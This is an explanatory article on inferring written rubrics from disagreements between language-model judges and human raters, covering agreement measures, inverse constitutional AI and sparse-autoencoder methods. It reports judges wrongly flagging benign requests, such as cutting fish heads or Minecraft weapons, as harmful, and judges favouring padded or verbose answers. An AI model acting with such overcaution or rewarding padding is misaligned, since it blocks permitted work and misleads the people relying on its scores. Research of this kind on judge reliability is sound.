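# Discovering evaluation rubrics from disagreements between a model judge and human raters

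## What is a model judge's rubric, and what does it mean for the judge to disagree with people?

A model judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or chooses the better of two answers. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots, flag harmful content and supply feedback for training. A rater is a person who does the same kind of scoring or choosing. Judges are cheaper and faster than raters, but the two often reach different verdicts. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to turn these verdicts and disagreements into short written rules that people can read and dispute.

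*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge". It describes judges that compare two answers, grade one answer on a scale, or grade an answer using a reference solution. Most work on discovering rubrics starts from comparisons of two answers.

### One pair, two verdicts

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" as an illustration. One response says yes, because meat in a split roll is a sandwich. The other says it depends on individual beliefs. Suppose a rater chooses the plain yes and a model judge chooses the hedge.

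A pairwise preference is a record of a prompt, two responses and the response that someone chose. The rater and the judge chose different responses in the hot dog example, so those two responses are a disagreement pair. Perhaps the rater followed a rule such as "prefer the response that answers directly", and the judge's choice fits "prefer the response that considers more than one view". A written rule like either of these is a criterion, and a set of criteria given to a judge is a rubric.

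The word "rubric" comes from education, where a rubric turns a teacher's tacit sense of quality into standards that another teacher can apply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. For the hot dog pair, a judge using a holistic rubric would decide only which answer is better. With an analytic rubric, it would give separate scores for qualities such as directness and balance. With an atomic rubric, it would answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first sentence answers the prompt. Chen and colleagues treat the holistic form as a precursor because it leaves the criteria unstated.

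"The judge's rubric" can mean either the text in the judge's prompt or the criteria that someone could write down afterwards to describe how the judge actually chooses. The two may not match because, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, the effective rule depends on the judge model as well as on the text. Discovery methods look for the second kind of rubric.

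### Measuring how often they differ

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which judge and rater choose the same response. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with a rater 85% of the time on the first part of each question, and two raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures fall to 66% and 63% when ties are included and GPT-4's verdict is counted as a tie if it changed after the two answers swapped places.

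So agreement between the same judge and the same raters can be 85% or 66%, depending on how one treats ties. The choice of pairs matters as much, because a judge can look better just from being tested on easier pairs. When Zheng and colleagues split their results by which two models had written the answers, agreement ran from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones.

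The rate at which two human raters agree is the natural baseline for a judge, and more recent studies report it too. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI systems, the judge and raters agreed on 86.7% of labels, while raters agreed with one another on 88.9%. When a judge disagrees with people about as often as they disagree with each other, the rate alone gives little reason to fault the judge.

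Percentage agreement has a further weakness: two parties can agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement one would expect by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the parties always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose a rater and a judge each choose the better response in the same 1,000 pairs. The rater picks the longer response 60% of the time, the judge picks it 70% of the time, and they agree on 65% of pairs. These three percentages determine how many pairs fall into each of the four combinations of their choices.

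| | Judge chose the longer | Judge chose the shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater chose the longer | 475 | 125 | 600 |
| Rater chose the shorter | 225 | 175 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If the judge and the human raters chose independently, each still picking the longer response at its own usual rate, both would pick the longer response in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and the shorter in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.65 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.24. This means the observed agreement rate of 65% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

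The result depends on how one labels the choices. If one instead labels them by position, as "response A" and "response B", and shuffles the order of every pair, chance agreement is 50% by design. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for measuring the traits that preference data reward, uses this version. On the 1,000 pairs above, it gives a kappa of 0.30 rather than 0.24, because it counts the shared leaning towards length as real agreement, while the first calculation treats it as chance. Neither is wrong, but a reader who compares kappas across papers should check which one each paper used.

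Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls furthest below the raw agreement rate when one label dominates. In an extreme case from *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators marked whether given steps of legal reasoning occurred in a model's text. They agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.14. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 96.5% agreement. Milder gaps are common. For example, one study of medical judges reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

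### Why the rate gives no reasons

Even a well-chosen kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three annotators and a model judge decided whether responses fitted a documented cultural norm. They agreed on 85.7% of 105 annotations, with a kappa of 0.72, almost exactly what *EUDAIMONIA* reports for its judge. But the annotators called 59.0% of responses aligned, and the judge only 48.6%. The judge was stricter in 13 of the 15 disagreements. This imbalance presumably has a cause, but the agreement rate and kappa would have been nearly the same without it.

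Knowing the direction of a disagreement still doesn't tell us the reason for it. Preference data record decisions but not the reasons for them, as Clifford and colleagues stress, and many reasons could explain the same decision. The two hot dog answers differ in directness, but also in tone, in how much they commit to, and very likely in length. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) identify this as the basic obstacle to inferring preferences from choices. The options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference drove the choice.

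Some disagreements may have no systematic reason, since *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds them concentrated on texts that also divide human annotators. Human raters are also not always right. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own, the raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

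When there are only a few dozen disagreements, reading them all is probably the best way to find the patterns, but preference datasets are usually too large for that. The portion of the MultiPref dataset that Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues analyzed has 10,000 conversations. At the 35% disagreement rate of the example above, a person would have to read 3,500 pairs, which would take 175 hours at three minutes each. They would then have to summarize what they read in a few rules without favoring whatever pattern they noticed first.

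### From principles to judgments, and back

The idea that a short list of rules could replace a large number of choices goes back to work at the AI company Anthropic. Training a chatbot on human feedback took tens of thousands of labels, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, observed that nobody can feasibly summarize so many labels. They instead started by writing 16 principles about harmlessness, and drew one at random for each comparison. A language model received the principle, a conversation and two candidate responses as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The procedure produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness without any human labels. Bai and colleagues called the set of principles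 a constitution. In the terms used above, it is a rubric, and the model applying it is a model judge.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of existing choices and looks for the short list of principles that best lets a language model recover them. Its algorithm proposes candidate principles and tests them on the data. Constitutional AI gives the judge a principle before it chooses, whereas the inverse method infers principles from choices already made. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show the original annotators used those principles.

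### Whose choices does the rubric explain?

A discovered rubric may describe the raters' choices, the judge's choices, or the difference between the two, depending on whose labels went into the analysis. Most published methods address the raters' choices, so their results don't account for the judge's behavior.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* studies the preferences of human raters. It finds features on which the two responses in a pair differ, then estimates how each feature is associated with the human choice, holding length constant. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, refusing the request is associated with a win rate 31 points lower. These data can't show whether a model judge would mark down the same refusals.

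*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies the judge's choices. In one example, a user asks how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, and the judge wrongly labels the request harmful. The method asks a separate model for concepts that support or oppose the label, and keeps those that match the words with the most influence on it. The resulting explanation is that the request is harmful because it involves cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry. The method then merges many explanations into general rules. On HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests, the rules reproduce 97% to 98% of the labels of two judges. This score measures how well the rules match the judge's labels, including its mistakes, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that any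 person agrees with the judge.

A criterion can describe both the judge's and the raters' choices well without explaining why they differ, so the disagreements need their own analysis. For example, if a rater and a judge each pick the longer response 70% of the time, "Prefer the longer response" describes both equally well. But when they disagree, the judge must pick the longer response in half the cases and the rater in the other half, so a preference for length doesn't explain their disagreements.

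Real data come close to this. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues scored how strongly various traits are associated with the choices of four sets of human raters and of GPT-4-Turbo on MultiPref. Their score is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait favors one response. For verbosity, the raters score between 0.30 and 0.37 and the judge 0.38. For formal language, the raters score between 0.10 and 0.13 and the judge 0.17. Verbosity is about three times as strong as formality in the human choices, but the judge exceeds the average rater by about 0.04 on verbosity and 0.055 on formality. A ranking of what raters like would put verbosity far ahead, and a reader could hardly tell from it that the judge differs from the raters about as much on formality as on verbosity.

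In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a statistical model of how a judge's scores differ from human ones. On Chatbot Arena data, all six judges they tested gave less credit for length than raters did. They report the same pattern for GPT-4-Turbo, although it leaned most towards verbosity on MultiPref. The difference in datasets may be enough to explain this conflict. The method also seems relevant, because Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the effect of length together with other features, including bold text, which the judges overvalued, while the MultiPref scores take one trait at a time. Long answers often have more formatting, so a judge could favor them for the formatting and still undervalue length itself.

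Maia Polo and colleagues caution that such a gap may reflect a bias in the judge or in the raters, or may be harmless. If the judge and the raters both favor the same feature, training the judge not to favor it moves its ratings further from those of the people it is supposed to imitate.

### Understanding and repair

People want discovered rubrics for two purposes. The first is to understand a judge or a dataset before relying on it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues found that some of the principles their method recovered from human choices favored verbose or redundant responses, which is useful to know before training a model on those choices. The second is to correct the judge or the data. Gajcin and colleagues describe a judge that flags "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" as harmful because it mentions a weapon, even though the setting is a video game. The explanation shows where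 the written criterion is too broad, so its owner can amend it to exclude fictional settings. Movva and colleagues corrected data by relabeling the LMArena examples in which voters had voted against refusals of harmful requests. A model trained on the relabeled data scored 37% better on safety with no loss in general performance.

The two purposes, repair and understanding, call for different evidence. For repair, the main test is whether the judge agrees with raters more often on held-out data, meaning pairs that weren't used to find the rubric. For understanding, the criterion must describe what caused the choice, and better agreement doesn't establish that. For example, if raters want complete answers, and complete answers tend to be long, a judge told to prefer length will agree with raters more often, but it will also favor answers that are long for other reasons. Zheng and colleagues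 built such answers in 2023 by taking 23 responses with numbered lists and inserting a rephrased copy of each list that added no information. Two of the three judges they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time.

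## How does inverse constitutional AI turn choices into written principles?

*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis and colleagues, describes the search for a short rubric as compression, because a few sentences replace many choices and inevitably fail to recover some of them. A language model proposes possible reasons for individual choices, and the algorithm keeps those that also fit other choices.

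### The optimization problem

Call the original choices y and a candidate rubric c. A language model M reads c and then makes its own choices, ŷ_M(c), on the same pairs. The aim is to find the rubric

c* = arg max agreement(y, ŷ_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here |c| is the number of criteria in the rubric and n is the limit on that number. The rubric's reconstruction accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices agree. Every pair has two responses, so guessing gives 50%.

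The limit n keeps the rubric readable and rules out the trivial solution of writing a separate criterion for every pair. The objective depends on the model M, so the best rubric for one model may not be the best for another. M is used here as an executor, the model or rule that combines several criteria into one verdict.

Because there are too many possible sentences to search through them all, Findeis and colleagues generate a limited pool of candidate criteria and test them against the data, as older rule-learning algorithms do.

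### Following one criterion through the five steps

Suppose a dataset has 200 pairs, including the hot dog pair, in which the rater chose the plain yes over the hedge.

The algorithm first generates candidate rules. A language model receives one pair of responses at a time, with the chosen response marked, and proposes rules that might explain the choice. Each rule must begin "Select the response that" and stay within ten words. Findeis and colleagues run every pair through two prompts, one neutral and one that describes the annotator as looking for bad responses, because a single prompt rarely gave them a good mix of flattering and unflattering explanations. For the hot dog pair, the neutral prompt might produce "Select the response that answers the question directly" and "Select the response that defines a sandwich by its ingredients". The other might produce "Select the response that ignores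 other points of view".

Many candidates from different pairs will be nearly identical, so the next step is to cluster them. An embedding model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then uses these numbers to sort the candidates into k groups. "Answers the question directly" would probably end up in the same group as "gets straight to the point" and "gives a clear yes or no".

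In the third step, the algorithm keeps one random candidate from each cluster, such as "answers the question directly", and drops the rest. The number of clusters, k, therefore controls how many candidates are tested, which is the step that uses the most compute. If k is too small, the algorithm may drop good criteria before testing them.

To test a criterion, a language model called the annotator model judges whether the criterion applies to each pair and, if so, which response the criterion favors. The model isn't shown which response the rater chose. Suppose it judges that "answers the question directly" applies to 90 of the 200 pairs, favoring the chosen response in 58 of them and the rejected response in 32. The criterion's coverage, the share of pairs to which it applies, is 45%. Its criterion accuracy, the share of those pairs where it favors the chosen response, is 58/90, or 64%.

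In the last step, the algorithm filters the criteria. By default, it discards any criterion with coverage below 10% and any that doesn't help recover the choices. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes, which gives our criterion a score of 26. It discards the rule about sandwich ingredients because the rule applies to a single pair, so its coverage is only 0.5% even though its accuracy is 100%.

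For N pairs, the score can also be written as

correct − incorrect = N × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A criterion that applies to 20 of the 200 pairs and is always right scores 20, the same as one that applies to all 200 and is right in 110 (55%). A weak criterion that applies to many pairs can therefore rank as high as a reliable one that applies to few. Dividing the score by N gives the strength measure in *Feedback Forensics*, because kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1 when chance agreement is 50%.

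The top n criteria, usually five, become the rubric. An optional second round of clustering removes near-duplicates from the top of the ranking. The executor then receives the whole list and chooses a response from each pair, with instructions to choose at random if no criterion applies. The list has no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria, and Clifford and colleagues show that this gap can change the verdicts.

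### Recovering rules that the researchers already know

Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on artificial choices, where they knew the rules in advance. They made three sets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The "orthogonal" set uses matters of taste on which a language model should have no strong preference. The "aligned" set rewards qualities that models already favor, and the "unaligned" set reverses the aligned set's labels. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo throughout and averaged the results over six runs.

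| Set | Stated rules | Agreement without a rubric | Agreement with the discovered rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Aligned | Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| Unaligned | False, useless and impolite answers | 0% | 84.4% |

The test used the same 30 pairs the algorithm learned from, so these results show that it can recover a rule but not that the rule would apply to new pairs. On the orthogonal set, rubrics with more criteria recovered more of the choices, from 75% with three criteria to 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three criteria would be enough for three rules only if the algorithm found each rule exactly once.

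The most accurate rubric for the orthogonal set includes two criteria that favor blue, although the paper gives the rule as green over blue. That rubric recovered 29 of the 30 choices. It could have recovered at most 20 if it had been wrong about all ten color pairs, so the labels probably favored blue and the paper's stated rule is probably reversed.

### Human choices, and the same choices reversed

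To test the method on human preferences, Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each labeled by four annotators, and took the majority choice as the label. Each run used 65 pairs to discover a rubric and another 65 to test it. They also ran the experiment with every label flipped, so that the response most annotators had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o wrote all the rubrics, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo applied them.

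| Labels | Executor | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Flipped | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

On the original labels, the rubric made little difference. GPT-4o lost about four points, or fewer than three of the 65 test pairs. On the flipped labels, GPT-4o gained almost 40 points by following criteria such as "Select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". GPT-3.5-Turbo still did worse than chance with the same rubrics, apparently because it couldn't follow rules that went so strongly against how it usually judges responses.

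The result for GPT-4o held up in a larger repeat with all 648 pairs, half for discovery and half for testing. GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the flipped labels with a rubric and 34% without. The rubrics also work to some extent for models that didn't write them. When Findeis and colleagues gave their best flipped-label rubric to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, the models agreed with 59% and 60% of the flipped labels, compared with 70% for GPT-4o.

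Reversing every verdict that GPT-4o gives without a rubric matches 72.3% of the labels on the smaller flipped test, which is more accurate than using the rubric. The rubric's advantage is that a person can read it and see what the opposite preferences are.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure is weak evidence of what current models can do. But stronger models don't seem to have greatly improved the results on ordinary human choices. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three datasets, and the rubrics recovered an average of 64.5% of held-out choices.

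### Why the disagreements are the informative pairs

A rubric can raise agreement with the raters only by changing the judge's verdicts, and a judge that already agrees with them has few verdicts to correct. The AlpacaEval results could therefore differ greatly between the two sets of labels, as they do, even if the algorithm found no better criteria for the flipped ones.

Let a be the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with the raters before it gets a rubric. Suppose the rubric corrects a share f of the disagreements and spoils a share b of the agreements. Then

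change in agreement = (1 − a) × f − a × b

A rubric that corrects 30% of the disagreements and turns 10% of the agreements into disagreements would add about one point if the judge starts at 72.6% agreement, as GPT-4o did on the original labels. It would add 19 points if the judge starts at 26.9%. On the aligned synthetic set, the judge started at 100%, so no rubric could raise its score.

Pairs on which the judge and raters already agree are also poor evidence about the rubric, because recovering a choice the judge would have made anyway doesn't show that the written criteria had any effect. A rubric that said only "choose the better response" would presumably recover around 73% of the original AlpacaEval choices with GPT-4o. On a disagreement pair, the judge without a rubric picks the response the raters rejected, so if it picks the raters' choice when given a rubric, the change is due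 to either the rubric or chance.

Flipping the labels raises the share of disagreement pairs from about a quarter to about three quarters, which makes it easy to see whether a rubric works. But the disagreements it creates are unusual, because most of them occur for the same reason: the flipped labels favor what people generally dislike. Findeis and colleagues expect most practical uses to fall between the two extremes. A real judge might differ from its raters on a quarter of pairs for several unrelated reasons, and some of those differences will be noise.

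The algorithm gives no extra weight to pairs on which the judge and rater disagree. Suppose they disagree on 50 of the same 200 pairs. "Answers the question directly" might apply to 30 of these 50 and be right in 24. On the other 150 pairs, it might be right in 34 cases and wrong in 26, which gives the same totals as before, 58 right and 32 wrong, and a score of 26. "Select the response that is factually accurate" might apply only to 100 pairs on which the judge and rater agree and be right in 80, for a score of 60. It would rank far above directness, but if the judge already looks for accuracy, adding this criterion to its prompt would change almost nothing. Adding the directness criterion would help with nearly half the disagreements.

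### Individuals, groups and biases

Because the method needs few examples, Findeis and colleagues also tried it on single users. They picked two Chatbot Arena users with different tastes, one with 12 recorded choices and the other with nine, and made a three-criterion rubric for each. Each rubric worked best on its own user's choices. Agreement rose from 83% without a rubric to 93% for the first user, and from 89% to 94% for the second. Averaged over six runs, these gains amount to about one pair for the first user and half a pair for the second. There were also no held-out choices, so the experiment does little more than demonstrate the idea.

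The group experiment used PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics with raters from many countries. Earlier research had found that people born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high and people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which the first group had chosen Mistral-7b and 80 in which the second group had rejected Llama-2-7b. The first group's rubrics mostly favored concise answers and recovered 77% of its choices, compared with 58% without a rubric. The second group's rubrics were more varied, often favored detail, and recovered 61% of its choices, compared with 57% without a rubric.

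Mistral-7b wrote every chosen response in the first group's data, so a rubric that merely described Mistral-7b's style would do as well as one that captured the group's preferences. The group may have liked the model's answers because they were concise, but it may also have liked them for other reasons that the rubric missed.

Findeis and colleagues used far more data to search for biases. They generated 400 candidate criteria from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They hand-picked the criteria that looked like undesirable biases, then tested these on about 13,000 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval. They used GPT-4o-mini as the annotator model to save money.

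The criterion "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was 57.1% accurate on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% accurate on PRISM, and it covered about 97% of pairs on both. On AlpacaEval it was only 52% accurate. A preference for numbered lists was much more accurate where it applied, at 73% on AlpacaEval and 72% on PRISM, but it covered just 12% and 18% of pairs. The algorithm still scores the length criterion higher on PRISM, because it casts about 15 more correct than incorrect votes per 100 pairs, compared with eight for lists. Favoring neutrality over information predicted choices better than chance on PRISM but worse than chance on Chatbot Arena.

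The wording "overly lengthy" probably comes from the prompt that asks for bad traits. The votes show that raters tended to choose the longer response, but not that they found it too long. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases, such as those involving gender, but they warn that the data may still contain some. The algorithm favors criteria that apply widely, so it could miss biases that affect only a small part of a dataset.

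### Which steps matter most

Findeis and colleagues removed or changed the steps one at a time to find out what each contributes. The table shows the resulting agreement on the synthetic sets and on AlpacaEval with flipped labels, again averaged over six runs.

| Version of the algorithm | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned | AlpacaEval, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% | 66.4% |
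| One neutral prompt, one criterion per pair | 82.2% | 89.4% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Five pairs in each generation prompt | 83.3% | 98.3% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| No removal of duplicates | 80.0% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

Removing the testing and filtering steps hurts performance by far the most, lowering it by 23 to 53 points. Evidently many of the model's guesses about why someone made a choice are poor, and the method works because it checks them against other choices. If you ask a model to explain some preferences but don't test its explanation, it may sound plausible yet predict the choices worse than chance, as happened on both sets with reversed labels.

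Since then, Findeis and colleagues have put more effort into testing in their public code. Newer versions produce better votes but need about three times as many model calls.

The other changes have mixed effects, and the results vary so much between runs that small differences mean little. Removing duplicate criteria seems to help on the orthogonal set and hurt on flipped AlpacaEval. Findeis and colleagues suspect that repeating a criterion helps when the executor is strongly biased against it. They still recommend removing duplicates in most cases because it saves money and makes the rubric easier to read.

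### Criteria that are too specific

After the first step, the algorithm can reject a bad criterion but can't rewrite it, so the final rubric can only be as good as the best of the original guesses. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, identify this as the algorithm's main weakness. When they ran it, many of the guesses were too closely tied to a single pair. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce.

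Clustering doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the hot sauce criterion is clustered with several more general ones about engaging with the user's interests. The algorithm keeps one member of the cluster at random, so it may keep the hot sauce criterion and discard the general ones before testing them. The filter will then probably remove the hot sauce criterion for low coverage, leaving nothing from that cluster.

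Henneking and Beger's first improved version uses a generation prompt that encourages more general criteria, and it picks the criterion closest to the center of each cluster instead of a random one. Their second version also changes the input used to generate criteria. For each pair of responses, they compute the difference between the two embeddings, on the theory that the reason for the choice lies in that difference. They do this separately for content, style and sentiment. They then cluster the pairs by these differences and give the model three similar pairs at once, to get a reason that applies to all three.

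They compared both versions with the original on three kinds of data. In the synthetic set, GPT-4o had rewritten responses to follow one of five known principles. The filtered set contains only pairs of responses with clearly different quality ratings. The realistic set is an unfiltered sample of Anthropic's harmlessness data. As a control, they tested a rubric of irrelevant criteria, such as preferring cats over dogs.

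| Data | Held-out pairs | Irrelevant rubric | Original algorithm | First improved version | Second improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Filtered | 500 | 47.0% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Realistic | 500 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% |

The changes help on the filtered data, where the second version gains five points. On the synthetic data, the largest gain is equivalent to one pair. The gain on the realistic data is negligible, and a rubric discovered from 1,000 relevant pairs does only about four points better than a control rubric about cats and dogs. Henneking and Beger note that the responses in this dataset often differ very subtly, and that people also struggle to guess which one was preferred. The data may therefore limit the results more than the algorithm does.

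Clifford and colleagues found that even with newer models, the original method still produces many overly specific criteria that apply to almost no pairs. In their variant, a model rewrites weak criteria using examples where they fail.

### Better guesses, or real reasons

Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that a single explanation misses much of what goes into a complex decision, so they collect several possible explanations for each choice. They have a language model stage a debate among personas, each of which can offer a different rationale, and derive the criteria from the debate. For the hot dog pair, one persona might argue that the rater wanted a direct answer and another that the rater enjoyed the confident tone. A language model or a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) then uses the criteria to predict choices.

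Kingslin and colleagues tested this method on two datasets of preferences about creative work, where quality is hard to reduce to one rule. It predicted choices better on average across the tasks than the existing methods they compared it with, including ones based on principles. Language models also preferred the resulting rubrics, but that is weak evidence that the rubrics describe human raters. A debate can produce a wider range of possible reasons, but the personas have no more information than a single model about which reason the rater actually had.

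Some datasets do record that reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses one called HelpSteer2, in which annotators explained their choices in writing. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says it doesn't speak whatever language that is and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer response politely asks what the two words mean. The annotator chose the longer one. A model that had to guess the reason might well infer a preference for detail, but the annotator objected to the shorter response's tone, which seemed snarky and dismissive.

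Bell and colleagues turn these explanations into candidate criteria and also change the later steps. They group candidates by a similarity threshold, so the number of clusters needn't be set in advance. They then have a model summarize the five most central candidates in each cluster, instead of picking one. To score a criterion, they divide its number of correct votes by its number of relevant pairs plus nine, which lowers the scores of rare criteria most. A criterion that is right in its only relevant pair scores 1/10, while "Answers the question directly", with 58 correct votes out of 90, would score 58/99, or 0.59.

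They then showed 51 people a rubric from this method and one from the original algorithm, which they had rerun with GPT-4.1-mini. For personal use, 41 preferred the new one. But half of the new rubric came from PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave, so this result isn't good evidence for the value of written explanations. The general statements brought in topics such as safety and fairness, which rarely come up in everyday comparisons, and everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness as a reason preferred the new rubric. Another 50 people rated the criteria one at a time and agreed about equally with those from each rubric.

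## Can criteria be found without asking a language model to guess the reasons?

Inverse constitutional AI can test only the reasons that a language model proposed, usually from a single pair. Showing the model more pairs helps little, because it can handle only a few examples at a time, as Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They instead search the whole dataset for patterns numerically, then have a language model describe them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* applies this idea to pairwise preferences. A language model still writes the criteria, but it describes how two responses differ, without needing to see which one the rater chose.

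### From two responses to a few differences

The method starts with an embedding of each response, a list of 1,536 numbers. Movva and colleagues subtract response B's embedding from response A's. The result reflects how the responses differ, but no single number in it has a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder makes the result readable. An autoencoder is a small neural network that converts its input into some intermediate numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It is sparse if only a few features can be nonzero for any one input. For an embedding difference e, it computes

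z = S(W(e − b) + c)

ê = Dz + d

Here z is the list of features, and ê is the rebuilt difference. W and D are tables of weights, and b, c and d are constants. S keeps the strongest features and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the error ‖e − ê‖² across all pairs.

Movva and colleagues use 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. Because the network has to rebuild each difference from only a few of these shared features, it tends to learn patterns that recur in many pairs. A positive value means that response A shows the feature more, and a negative value means that response B does. For the hot dog pair, with the plain yes as response A, "gives a definitive answer" might be +2 and "considers both sides" −1.5, with most of the others at zero.

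The limit of four active features per pair is an average. The network follows *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) in keeping the strongest values across a whole batch of pairs, so a pair of very different responses can have more than four active features, and a pair of similar ones can have fewer.

Sparse autoencoders usually have far more than 32 features, but Movva and colleagues found that adding more mostly produces near-duplicates and doesn't predict choices any better. Some of the added features are new, though. On the Community Alignment dataset, 32 features include 24 distinct ones with usable names, and 128 features include 72. The default of 32 therefore captures the main differences but misses many smaller ones.

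### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues give GPT-5 five response pairs whose values are in the feature's top 5% and ask it to describe how response A differs from response B. They repeat this with other pairs to get five candidate names.

Movva and colleagues then test each name on 300 other pairs. GPT-5-mini reads the name and decides whether it fits response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). The name's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's actual values. They keep the best of the five names if its correlation is statistically significant after a correction for testing many features, and otherwise drop the feature.

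On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 features get a name that passes. When Movva and colleagues replaced the sparse autoencoder with principal component analysis, an older technique that describes every pair using all 32 patterns, the average fell to 4.9. Sparsity evidently makes the features much easier to name.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) supports using correlation, one of only five of the 18 measures that pass its sanity checks. Testing a name only on inputs where the feature is strong fails those checks. Movva and colleagues sample from all pairs where the feature is active, weakly or strongly, but leave out pairs where it is zero. Their test could therefore fail to catch a name that is too broad and also fits many of those zero pairs.

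The test is also fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average fidelity is 0.33. This matters because a feature can predict choices well while its name predicts them badly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* puts a limit on this loss in the simpler case where a feature is either present or absent. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property. Then

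S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the feature, share that don't fit the name)

Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that also have the feature, and recall is the share of texts with the feature that also fit the name. Suppose 10% of texts have the feature, 10% fit the name, and the feature raises the win rate by 30 points. If precision and recall are both 90%, δ is 0.11, so texts that fit the name must win at least 19 points more often than others. If both are 70%, δ is 0.33, and the formula no longer guarantees that texts that fit the name win more often.

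### From differences to preferences

None of the steps so far use the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues call the differences found in this way measurable preferences, because the dataset could show whether people care about them. Expressed preferences are the differences that actually predict the choices. To find these, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

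Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, both in standard deviations, and σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures how the feature is associated with the choice when the difference in length is held constant. Without the length term, features that are merely proxies for length appear among the strongest preferences.

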